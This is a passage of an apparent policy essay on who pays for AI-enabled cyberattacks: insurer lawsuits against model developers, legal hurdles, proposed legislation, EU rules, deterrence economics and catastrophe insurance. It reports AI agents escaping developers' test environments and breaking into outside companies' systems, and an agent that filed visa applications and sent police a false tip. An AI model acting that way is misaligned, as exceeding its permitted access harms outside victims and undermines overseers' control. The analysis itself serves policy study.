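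How much of the wholesaler's $335,000 covered loss an insurer could recover may depend on what the court treats as property damage. The $60,000 for rebuilding servers and data looks most like property damage. If the court agrees, the $110,000 of lost income that followed may be recoverable too. The remaining $165,000, for investigators, lawyers, letters, credit monitoring and the employees' lawsuits, is harder to connect to damaged property. If the court decides that scrambled data isn't damaged property, the developer may owe nothing at all. Courts have disagreed about this, mostly in disputes over insurance policies. An insurer would face the same question with all three kinds of attack.

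The wholesaler's own security also affects how much the developer owes. Suppose a jury assigns 60% of the blame to the criminals, 30% to the wholesaler for an unpatched VPN, and 10% to the developer of a rented model. The total loss, including business from customers who left, is $395,000. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer owes $39,500. California lets a victim collect all its financial losses from any one defendant, less the victim's own share, so the developer there could owe $276,500. In a few states, including Virginia and Maryland, a victim that was at all careless can recover nothing.

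If an escaped agent came in through the same VPN, no criminals would share the blame. If the wholesaler still bore 30% of it, the developer would owe $276,500 under either of the first two rules. The developer might use the insurer's own records to argue that the wholesaler's share should be higher, since those records would show whether an outside scan had found the flaw and whether the insurer had warned the wholesaler about it.

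### Which model was it?

To recover from a developer, the insurer must know which model the criminals used, and it won't learn that from a ransom note. If the criminals rented access to a model, its developer has account records, but the insurer needs some reason to suspect that developer before a court will let it demand those records. By then the developer may have deleted them under its ordinary retention rules. If the criminals downloaded a model, only they have the records, unless police seize their computers or the criminals leave a server exposed.

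California's experience suggests that developers may strongly resist disclosure. Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. A private plaintiff whose case survives a motion to dismiss can ask a judge to order disclosure, but a wholesaler would start with less leverage than a state.

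Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980) involved women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken decades earlier. They couldn't tell which company had made it, so California's Supreme Court let them recover from the makers according to market share. Courts have rarely extended that approach to other products. It would also fit AI badly, because the drug had harmed all of those women, while many ransomware victims would have lost the money even if no AI model had been involved.

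When an agent escapes, its developer has the best records of what it did, though the victim may have its own. Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack because it had logs and people who could read them. A forty-person wholesaler probably couldn't, and might never learn that an agent had been in its systems unless the developer disclosed it.

| Step | Criminals rent a model | Criminals download a model | Developer's agent escapes |
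|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to a stranger | Disputed, stronger after warning signs | Weak | Strong |
| Carelessness | Strong only if the developer ignored alarms | Must attack the release itself | Strong if the test was badly isolated |
| Loss wouldn't have happened otherwise | Hard to prove | Hard to prove | Usually clear |
| Criminal's choice | Serious obstacle | Worse, as others may have changed the model | No obstacle |
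| Purely financial loss | Serious obstacle | Serious obstacle | Serious obstacle |
| Victim's own security | Reduces the award, or bars it in some states | Same | Same |
| Proof of which model | Developer's account records | Almost none | Developer's logs |

An insurer has to win at nearly every step. With an independent four-in-five chance at each of the six steps other than the wholesaler's own security, it would have a 26% chance overall. If an agent escaped, causation and the criminal's choice would mostly stop being obstacles, and the same odds at the other four steps would give a 41% chance. On a $310,000 claim, the expected recovery before legal fees would be about $81,000 in the first case and $127,000 in the second. A contested case with expert witnesses could easily cost more than either amount.

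### Other legal grounds

Product liability lets a victim sue over a defective product, sometimes without proving carelessness, and it protects bystanders as well as buyers. Courts are still deciding whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product claims against the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot app, over her son's death. But product liability also usually excludes purely financial loss. And because it applies to products that a company sells or distributes, it may not cover an experimental agent that escaped before release, which is where the insurer's negligence claim is strongest.

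Public nuisance, the claim in California's suit, covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with rights shared by the whole community, such as clean water. States have used it against companies whose products caused widespread harm, with mixed results. Paint makers agreed to pay $305 million over lead paint in California, while Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment. A private company can sue only if its injury differs in kind from everyone else's. If an AI agent wrecked a firm's servers, that firm might qualify, but a firm that had only spent money on protection, like every other business, probably wouldn't.

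Hacking laws offer a possible way around the rule on financial loss. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue for the cost of responding to a break-in and for income lost while their systems are down. But it requires an intentional break-in and expressly rules out suits over negligently designed software. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told senators that the intent requirement, which lawmakers wrote with human culprits in mind, could limit hacking laws in some AI cases (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). An insurer would have to show that the developer itself, not just its agent, meant to break in.

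Developers might also invoke Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability as publishers of what other people post. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, explains that such rules rest on an old distinction between a telephone company, which isn't responsible for what its callers say, and a newspaper, which is responsible because it chooses its words. A German court ruled in 2026 that Google's AI search summaries were Google's own words. American courts needn't follow that ruling, but a model that writes malware is producing new text for its user, so its developer looks more like the newspaper. Section 230 should be irrelevant to an escaped agent, which isn't publishing anyone's posts.

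A contract with the developer can block an otherwise valid claim. The wholesaler may use the developer's chatbot for its newsletters, for example. OpenAI's standard terms for individual users cap its liability at the greater of $100 or a year's fees, and business terms usually contain caps too. A developer could argue that such a cap covers any dispute with that customer. Courts should be reluctant to apply the chatbot's terms to an unrelated break-in, and many refuse to enforce caps in cases of gross negligence, but the argument would still make the case slower and more expensive. If the wholesaler has never used the developer's products, it has not agreed to any limit on its claim.

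### How insurers' suits against technology companies have gone

Insurers have sued technology and security vendors over cyberattacks, and the most important ruling came from Delaware in February 2026. Blackbaud stores donor records for charities and schools. In 2020 criminals got into its servers with a customer's password and copied donors' data. Blackbaud told its clients they didn't need to do anything, then sent them instructions for investigating the breach themselves. Travelers and several other insurers covered 97 of these clients, reimbursed more than $2.1 million of their costs, and sued Blackbaud.

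The trial court dismissed the insurers' case twice. It wanted separate details for each client and didn't accept that Blackbaud's broken promises had caused the expense. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed. Seitz wrote that the insurers could combine their claims because the clients had signed identical contracts and incurred similar costs. The insurers had paid about $22,000 per client on average, too little to justify a separate lawsuit for each. The ruling could make small cyber claims worth pursuing when one failure hits many customers.

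The ruling has much less bearing on model developers. The insurers had also sued for negligence, but the trial court dismissed that claim and they didn't appeal that dismissal. Only their breach of contract claim survived, and the wholesaler has no contract with the developer of a model that criminals used. The insurers also haven't won yet. The case went back to the trial court, where Blackbaud can still rely on the damage caps in its contracts.

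Other suits fit the same pattern. Ace American, a Chubb company, sued the file-transfer company Accellion after a Boston law firm paid more than $2 million in ransom. Accellion blamed the law firm for not updating its emergency contacts, and the case settled in December 2022, according to HeplerBroom's *Cyber Insurance Subrogation Claims*. Bloomberg Law's *Chubb Unit Sues Data, Cyber Firms Over Ransomware Costs* (2025) reports that Ace sued the security company Trustwave and the data company Congruity 360 in September 2025, over a ransomware attack on a staffing company that had cost Ace more than $500,000. Ace says Congruity 360's contract required it to set up multi-factor login and it never did.

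Delta Air Lines brought its own suit against CrowdStrike over the faulty update of July 2024, which it says cost it about $500 million. CrowdStrike says their contract limits its liability to less than $10 million. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta proceed with claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, which might allow it to recover more than the cap. Trespass is also a natural claim against a developer whose agent enters a stranger's computer. But Delta had a large loss and a direct relationship with CrowdStrike, and the judge did not decide whether the claims would succeed.

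Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery* now expect some vendors to limit their liability or the right of customers' insurers to sue. They also expect insurers to read vendor contracts more closely before selling a policy. After an ordinary attack on the wholesaler, the wholesaler's insurer would have a better case against the contractor that promised to maintain the VPN than against the developer of the model the criminals used.

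### The suits against OpenAI

Hugging Face had the strongest claim against OpenAI but chose not to pursue it. In late July its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI to release the full record of its agents' activity and provide $100 million worth of computing power for security research.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York nonprofit, filed the first suit on September 29. The group argues that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law, and it cites AB 316. "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," the group says in its complaint. It wants a court order barring OpenAI from entering other people's computers without permission, and doesn't ask for damages. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. The group first has to show that it has the right to sue. It bases that claim on the staff time and money it spent responding to the hack.

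California sued OpenAI on November 16, becoming the first state to sue over the attacks, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Models’ Attacks on Hugging Face, Other Companies* (Jones, 2026). Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of violating the state's consumer protection law by misleading the public about its safeguards, and of creating a public nuisance. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI ran its tests. He wants the court to order changes, impose civil penalties and make OpenAI give up profits from practices he considers dangerous.

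None of that money would go to Hugging Face or its insurer, but the suit could still help them. Evidence of what OpenAI knew before July might become public, and if the state won at trial, a later plaintiff might not have to prove the same facts. If the parties settled, as large companies and states often do, later plaintiffs would have little to rely on.

No victim of an escaped agent, and no victim's insurer, is known to have sued for its losses. A likely reason is that the known break-ins have done little measurable damage so far, and a victim whose main cost is a few weeks of investigation has little to gain from a novel lawsuit. Reluctance to sue OpenAI doesn't explain it, since Jones mentions more than 30 suits against the company over a single mass shooting.

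In March 2026 Nippon Life's American company sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged a woman to reopen a case against the insurer that she had already settled. Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026) lists the insurer's claims as interference with a contract, abuse of process and practicing law without a license. The suit does not involve subrogation, because Nippon Life is suing over its own injury rather than a policyholder's.

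### Proposals in the Senate

Several senators want to settle the question through legislation. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led a hearing on escaped agents on September 30, 2026, and said developers should be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, then introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

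Recklessness, which usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, is harder to prove than carelessness. A reckless-design rule would therefore help insurers only if it removed other obstacles, for example by letting victims recover purely financial losses. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Hawley has also said developers should face product-liability standards. Those could be easier for a victim to meet than a recklessness standard. Ohm urged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability. Strict liability would remove the argument over carelessness when an agent escapes, but the insurer would still need rules that let it recover its customer's financial losses.

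A separate Senate draft would give developers a "duty of care" and let the commerce secretary ask for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). This could be worse for insurers than no bill, because they couldn't sue under the federal duty if only the government could enforce it, and the override might remove AB 316 and other state rules that help insurers.

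In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The Trump administration has relied on a voluntary pledge by AI executives, which the president called "morally binding" but which an insurer couldn't enforce. Legislators were still debating in mid-November, and any bill that doesn't pass by January 3, 2027 lapses with the current Congress.

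### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has gone further than Congress, but its new rules do not cover losses suffered by businesses. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of carelessness.

The directive removes two of the insurer's hardest problems. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume that its product was defective if it refuses. A manufacturer also remains fully liable even if a third party, such as a hacker, helped cause the damage. The directive also lets an insurer that has paid a victim take over the victim's claim.

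But only individuals can be victims under the directive. It covers death and injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial loss. If the wholesaler were a German company, neither it nor its insurer could recover any of the $335,000 this way. A self-employed accountant who used one laptop for both home and work might claim for the laptop and the family photographs on it, but not for the clients' files. The directive also excludes free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, which would include some downloaded models.

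European businesses therefore still depend on each country's ordinary negligence law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion directive that would have made it easier for companies as well as individuals to get evidence about AI systems and prove causation, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

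## Whether liability would change what developers do

If victims win damages from a model developer, the money helps them, but it makes other firms safer only if the developer changes how it builds, tests or sells its models. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) gives the usual reason to expect such changes, which is that a company that must pay for harm gains by looking for dangers and building protections before release. The more the company expects to pay, the stronger this incentive is.

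### The payment a developer expects

In the standard economic account, a developer takes enough care when its expected liability equals the harm its model adds, because it then saves money by taking any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

Expected payment = chance of recovery × harm

The chance of recovery is the share of the added harm, including harm to victims who never sue, that victims and their insurers get back from the developer. Suppose a model adds 10,000 attacks a year and each costs $200,000, or $2 billion in total. If victims and their insurers recover 5% of that, the developer pays $100 million.

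| Yearly precaution | Cost | Harm prevented | Developer's saving at 5% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who review accounts that set off alarms | $10 million | $400 million | $20 million |
| Identity checks on users who want hacking help | $60 million | $600 million | $30 million |

Both precautions are worth taking, but the developer gains only from the first. If the developer pays for 5% of the harm, it will buy a precaution only when each dollar spent prevents at least $20 of harm. Some cheap, useful precautions meet that threshold, so weak liability is better than none.

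Given the legal barriers to recovery, 5% may be too high for attacks by criminals. If one victim in ten could tell which model the criminals used, half of those sued, and a quarter of the suits succeeded in full, victims would recover 1.25% of their losses. At that rate, even the reviewers would cost the company more than they saved it. The share should be much higher when a developer's own agent breaks in, because the developer has the logs and cannot blame a criminal. Current law therefore gives developers a stronger reason to isolate their test networks than to monitor their paying customers, even if the customers do more damage.

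Lawsuits also bring legal fees, bad publicity and lost management time, even when the company wins. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports two such burdens that Anthropic disclosed. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had demanded information from the company, and the insurance that protects its managers from lawsuits was becoming more expensive. For cyberattacks, these burdens have probably affected developers more than damages have, since no victim's insurer is known to have won any.

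Developers pay large sums when victims are easy to identify. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books, because it had downloaded pirated copies. The authors could look for their titles on a list, and copyright law lets courts award a set amount per work without proof of loss. Ransomware victims have no similar list to check and no set award, so they would have to prove their losses.

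### Making up for the victims who never recover

When victims are unlikely to recover their losses, economists usually recommend larger damages. In a 1998 law review article, Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell set out the rule that damages should equal the harm divided by the chance that the defendant will have to pay. If that chance is 5%, a victim who lost $200,000 and won would receive $4 million. If 10,000 victims each lost that much, 500 would win, and the developer would pay $2 billion, the full amount of the harm.

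American courts would probably not go that far. They generally reserve punitive damages, the part of an award that exceeds the loss, for conduct worse than carelessness. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards with punitive damages of ten or more times the loss would be constitutional. In 2007 it added that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, which is close to the multiplier's purpose. With punitive damages at nine times the loss, the developer in the example would pay $1 billion, half the harm its model adds.

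Courts would also have to know the chance of recovery. If they assumed 5% and the true chance was 10%, the developer would pay twice the harm on average. Larger awards would attract more lawsuits and raise that chance, so a multiplier that was right in the first year might be too high by the third.

Weil also supports larger damages because nobody could collect a judgment after a disaster that destroyed the legal system, and no company or insurer could pay for a million deaths (AXRP podcast interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, 2024). *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends expanding punitive damages to address such uninsurable risks. A court could then make a company pay for a disaster that it risked but did not cause.

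For example, an escaped agent might do $1 million of damage through carelessness that also carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $500 billion disaster. The expected cost of that disaster is $50 million, so the company would owe $51 million. But if the jury put the chance at 1 in 100,000, the company would owe only $6 million, and the jury would have no record of past disasters to help it choose between the two estimates. An award of $51 million would also far exceed the Supreme Court's ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, accepts that existing law is inadequate and proposes three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

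### Added harm and total harm

A developer should pay only for offensive uplift, the harm its model adds, and not for every attack in which criminals used the model. Suppose criminals use the model in 50,000 attacks a year costing $10 billion, but would have carried out 40,000 of them with older tools. If attacks cost the same on average, the model adds $2 billion of harm. If honest users gain $6 billion a year from it, society is better off with the model. But a developer that had to pay the full $10 billion would withdraw it, because it could not charge those users more than the $6 billion they gain.

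A low chance of recovery can hide this mistake. If courts held the developer liable for all 50,000 attacks and victims recovered 20% of their losses, the developer would pay $2 billion, which is the right total, but its incentives would still be wrong. One filter might prevent 5,000 attacks that only this model made possible, saving victims $1 billion. Another might turn away 5,000 gangs that then do the same damage with their old tools, saving victims nothing. Each filter would cut the developer's payment by $200 million, so liability would give the developer no reason to prefer the first.

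Even when a gang uses a model in an attack, the model may add only part of the damage. If the gang would have done $100,000 of damage without the model and did $300,000 with it, the model added $200,000. Courts require proof that the loss wouldn't have happened without the model, but jurors who hear that AI had a part in most ransomware attacks may take its involvement as proof that it caused the loss.

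### When criminals can switch models

A developer's care may not prevent an attack if the criminal can use another model. Suppose the developer in the first example blocks everyone behind the 10,000 added attacks, but 80% of the attacks go ahead with a rival's model. The developer has prevented 2,000 attacks and $400 million in losses. If it had let all the attacks through and had to pay the full $2 billion, $1.6 billion of that would be for harm it couldn't have stopped.

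Switching models seems easy. The group that broke into 24 firewalls in October left signs of using Claude Code and two Chinese models. Honest users switch too, as Hugging Face did when commercial tools refused to help investigate a break-in at the company.

If two developers sell equally useful models, any criminal turned away by one can use the other. Neither developer alone adds any harm, though together they add $2 billion. A court that made each developer pay only for the harm it alone added would collect nothing, unless the law made developers jointly liable.

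The excuse is weakest for the developer with the most capable model, because for a while criminals have nothing as good to switch to. In June 2026 Anthropic said that many other companies might have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without similar safeguards, according to a personal blog post, *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). Anthropic benefits if people see its rivals as less careful, but the forecast gives a rough idea of how long a lead might last. If the developer in the example stays eight months ahead, and 80% of criminals can switch after that, it could prevent about $1.5 billion of the $2 billion of harm in the first year, but only $400 million in the second. Liability would therefore do the most good in the months after a new model's release.

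Open models further weaken the case for liability. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has predicted "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" because of them. OpenAI mostly sells access to closed models, so it would gain from limits on open ones. Kahn lists possible damage to open-source AI as a drawback of strict liability. A company that lets anyone download its model can't watch what users do, so its main protection against lawsuits would be to stop publishing models.

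American courts would also struggle to collect from a Chinese developer with no assets in the United States. Strict liability might lead American companies to stop releasing open models while criminals kept downloading Chinese ones. Liability would then prevent attacks only to the extent that the American models had been better, and honest users would have fewer models to choose from.

### What defenders gain

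*The limits of liability* (Weil 2024) begins its case for suing developers by arguing that AI companies and their customers get most of the benefits of more capable models, while other people bear most of the risk. That is a fair description of a chatbot that writes newsletters, but not of a model that finds software flaws. Researchers used an OpenAI model to find the WordPress flaw, and the fix protected millions of site owners who had never paid OpenAI. Owners who were slow to install the fix were in more danger for a time.

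Anthropic has tried to favor defenders by giving selected organizations access to Mythos so they can find and fix flaws first. In June it extended this program, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, according to the same blog post. These organizations' customers also benefit, although they do not pay Anthropic.

A developer that must pay for the harm but can't charge for this protection may hold back a useful model. The table compares three ways of handling a hypothetical model. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year, and the gain to society excludes any benefit to customers beyond the price they pay.

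| | Sell to everyone | Sell only to checked users | Don't release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit before liability | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Harm the model adds | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Harm it prevents for non-customers | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Gain to society | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Developer's profit at 5% recovery | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Developer's profit at full recovery | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Society does best when the developer sells only to checked users. The developer does so with full recovery, but with 5% recovery it sells to everyone. However, full recovery leaves only a small profit on sales to checked users. If those sales brought in only $0.4 billion, the developer would lose $0.1 billion on them. It would then keep the model to itself, and society would lose $2.4 billion a year.

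The legal rule affects this outcome. A court deciding whether a developer was careless can consider what security testers and software makers would lose from a stricter filter. Under strict liability, the court doesn't consider those losses, because the developer pays for the harm however useful its model was. Weil acknowledges that liability alone is a poor tool for supplying public goods, benefits that people enjoy whether or not they pay. A government that wanted both strict liability and more defensive research would probably have to pay for some of the research.

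### Whether developers could pay

Liability deters a company less when the damages would exceed everything it owns. A company with $1 billion loses no more from a $50 billion judgment than from a $1 billion one, so liability gives it no reason to pay for precautions that would only reduce the damages from $50 billion to $1 billion. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it couldn't pay a judgment in full.

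Trout asked whether the leading developers could pay a $20 billion judgment, about the most that private insurers would cover for one company. Using figures from mid-2025, he judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay but many smaller developers could not. OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed more money from investors. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $2 billion a year.

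Anthropic's finances now look very different. In October 2026 it filed an S-1, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the American public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion, had $131 billion on hand, and took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter. A $20 billion judgment would use up about 15% of its cash. The $100 million expected payment in the first example is about thirteen hours of its revenue, and the full $2 billion is about eleven days. The largest developers can clearly pay for ordinary cybercrime, so the problem is how little they expect to pay.

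Anthropic could cover an attack like NotPetya, which cost about $10 billion, but a larger disaster could exceed its cash. In 2015 Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge estimated that a cyberattack on the power grid in the northeastern United States could cost between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. If Anthropic owed $500 billion for such an attack, its cash would cover about a quarter. It has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, by Mowshowitz's count, while Fortune put its total commitments at about $895 billion after a November filing. In a bankruptcy, victims would share what was left with other creditors, including its computing suppliers.

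Smaller companies can fail well before that. According to Kahn's newsletter, Character.AI, the chatbot company in the Florida case, filed for bankruptcy in October. Whatever the reason, anyone with an unpaid claim against it must now wait with its other creditors.

Trout doubts that solvency matters most. He thinks Altman, or Elon Musk at the AI company xAI, would not behave much differently if the law made his company keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because both are racing for a market they believe will be enormous. Supporters of liability hope it would instead lead to what Hyperdimensional describes as a "race to the top" in safety.

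Liability is more likely to lead developers to monitor their models better than to release them later, because delay is expensive. Anthropic takes in about $5.6 billion a month. If a new model brought in a fifth of that, a month's delay would cost about $1.1 billion in sales. The model in the first example adds $167 million of harm a month, so even a developer that paid for all of it would release on time unless the extra month let it remove about half of the harm for the following year or more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors that delaying or restricting releases could hurt its competitive position.

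### The insurance developers carry

Developers have little insurance against AI claims. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI* cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) treats that figure as an upper estimate because people disputed it. OpenAI was considering insuring itself by setting aside some of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. Anthropic paid part of its copyright settlement from its own funds.

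A year later Anthropic told investors that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe. Sellers reports that Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses with no upper limit. Those protect people who have contracts with Anthropic, and the wholesaler has no such contract.

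Developers' existing insurance policies cover cyberattacks poorly. Trout expects small claims over a model's mistakes to be mostly covered, and says a few cyber policies might pay if a carelessly built agent made a customer's data breach worse. But he is nearly certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are the most likely sources of very large cyber losses.

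Thin insurance has some benefit for safety. OpenAI would bear everything above $300 million itself, so its policy does little to make it careless about large accidents. But that limit also gives its insurers little reason to supervise it. If they saw a 1% yearly chance of paying the full $300 million, they would expect to lose $3 million a year, which wouldn't pay for a thorough inspection of a company that size. Any pressure on a leading developer to be careful therefore has to come mostly from the losses it would pay itself.

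### What a developer can change, and who can check

A developer can do several things to reduce the harm its models add, and some are much easier for outsiders to verify than others.

| Step | What a court could check after a loss | What an insurer could check beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Limit who gets the strongest hacking abilities | How the attacker's account won approval | The rules and a sample of approvals |
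| Watch accounts for misuse | Alarms on that account and how staff responded | How many planted test accounts the staff catch |
| Release a model in stages | Release dates and internal test results | The same, before release |
| Tell software makers about flaws | Dated messages | Dated messages, which the makers can confirm |
| Keep logs | Whether records of the attack exist | How long the company keeps records |

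An insurer could learn more than a court about how well a developer monitors its users. If the insurer opened 200 accounts whose users behaved like criminals and the developer caught 150, the insurer could estimate that the developer catches 75% of such users, give or take six points. A court sees only the account that led to the lawsuit. If the developer stopped 990 criminals out of 1,000, ten trials could still follow, and each jury would hear about a criminal the developer missed.

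Notifying software makers is the easiest precaution to prove, because both sides have the messages. It is harder to judge whether a developer should have waited longer before a release or spent more on research into controlling its agents. Under negligence, a developer has most reason to take the precautions a jury can see, and might neglect the rest. Strict liability avoids that problem because any precaution that prevents a loss saves the developer money, whether or not a jury would have heard of it.

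Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulators write proper rules. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability deals directly with the main problem, the risk that developers impose on others. Weil's argument is stronger when an agent escapes, because the developer knows far more about its own tests than a regulator does, and the victim can show where the attack came from. When criminals rent a model, victims often can't show that, so even strict liability would give developers only a weak incentive to take precautions. A regulator could require monitoring without linking any particular loss to the model.

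Liability could also have unintended effects on access to models. Kahn warns that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. A developer that was liable for everything its customers did with a model might prefer to use the model itself and sell the finished work.

Keeping logs helps developers discover harm their models have done, but it also exposes them to lawsuits. In October Anthropic revealed that one of its research agents had tried to fill in State Department visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Neither had much effect. Kahn reports that Anthropic seems to have discovered the incidents only months later, when it reviewed its logs. If it had deleted its records after thirty days, nobody would have known about the incidents or been able to sue over them.

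Courts can penalize a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but they rarely object to routine deletion before then. A developer that fears being sued therefore has more reason to delete its logs quickly. Lawmakers could reverse that incentive by letting courts presume that the developer's carelessness allowed an attack if it can't produce logs it should have kept. A careful company would then want to keep its records, because they would be its best defense.

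### Liability and disclosure

The White House changed its position on this trade-off within about a month. When the administration's AI task force ordered incident reporting in October, it warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On November 12 it advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for cyber incidents for the next twelve months and possibly longer (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). An administration official told Eastland that the old standards for taking action might discourage companies from sharing important information.

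Fines could discourage developers from reporting break-ins by their AI agents. Suppose an agency would fine a developer $50 million for a break-in but has only a 10% chance of discovering it without a report. Staying quiet costs the developer $5 million on average, while reporting costs $50 million. If the agency waives the fine for companies that report promptly, reporting might cost only about $3 million in lawsuits and bad publicity, so the developer would report. The waiver works only if companies that stay quiet still face the fine. If the agency fined no one, staying quiet would cost nothing and reporting would still cost about $3 million, so the developer would stay quiet.

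Aviation has used a conditional waiver for decades. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The waiver can cover a near miss, but not an accident or a crime. A similar rule for AI would protect a developer that reported an escaped agent if the agent did no damage, but not if it wrecked the wholesaler's servers.

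The government probably gives up little deterrence. The recommendation concerns regulators and doesn't affect private lawsuits, and California's case against OpenAI doesn't depend on federal agencies. No federal agency is known to have fined a developer over an escaped agent, although the Federal Trade Commission had threatened legal action over product safety after the president's pledge with AI executives. More deterrence would be lost if agencies made the relief permanent or extended it to incidents that hurt outsiders.

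Evidence that liability discourages developers from disclosing incidents is also mixed, because legal threats can prompt disclosure too. Anthropic reported its incidents without a promise of leniency, though months after they happened. OpenAI told California's attorney general about its own losses of control while he was investigating the company.

Disclosure could strengthen private liability if the reports reach the victims. Suppose escaped agents do $50 million of damage a year to outside companies, and a victim that knows whose agent did it has the 41% chance of recovery worked out earlier. If one victim in ten finds out, developers expect to pay about $2 million a year. If reports raise that to nine in ten, developers expect to pay about $18 million, which could easily outweigh the fines that agencies had waived.

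Notifying victims would cost developers about $16 million a year, so waiving government fines alone wouldn't persuade them to do it. The law would have to require notification and set a penalty larger than what developers save by staying silent.

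## Compulsory cover, shared pools, catastrophe bonds and public backstops

A disaster can cost more than a developer or an insurer can pay. The rest falls on the victims, or on the government if it decides to help. Lawyers, insurers and policy researchers have proposed several ways to arrange funding in advance. Some would collect it from AI developers, and others would help the victims' insurers regardless of who caused the loss.

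| Design | Who pays first | Who pays last | What triggers payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance through a developers' mutual | The mutual, an insurer that the developers own | The developer at fault, above the policy limit | A listed catastrophe for which the developer is liable |
| Shared liability | The developer at fault | The other developers | Damages beyond what the first developer can pay |
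| AI catastrophe bond | Investors | The developer, once the bond money runs out | A court award, a measured event or an industry-wide loss total |
| Cyber catastrophe bond | The insurer | The insurer again, once the bond money runs out | Usually the insurer's own losses passing a set level |
| Federal terrorism program | Insurers | The government and insurers together, up to $100 billion | The Treasury certifies an act of terrorism |
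| Layered federal backstop | Private insurers | The government | An official certifies a catastrophic AI failure |

### The nuclear model

Several of these proposals borrow from nuclear power. American utilities largely stayed out of nuclear power at first because they couldn't buy affordable insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Today a reactor's private insurance pays about the first $500 million after an accident, and all the country's reactor operators share the next $13 billion or so, roughly $137 million for each of about 95 reactors.

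*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers, brokers and AI researchers, describes the government as the third layer of cover for US nuclear accidents. But the Price-Anderson Act caps the industry's liability at the insurance available to it (*Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). Congress has promised to act if an accident costs more, but hasn't named a sum, so victims can't be sure of full payment. European limits are lower. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists the layers in the Paris Convention as at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from a group of states.

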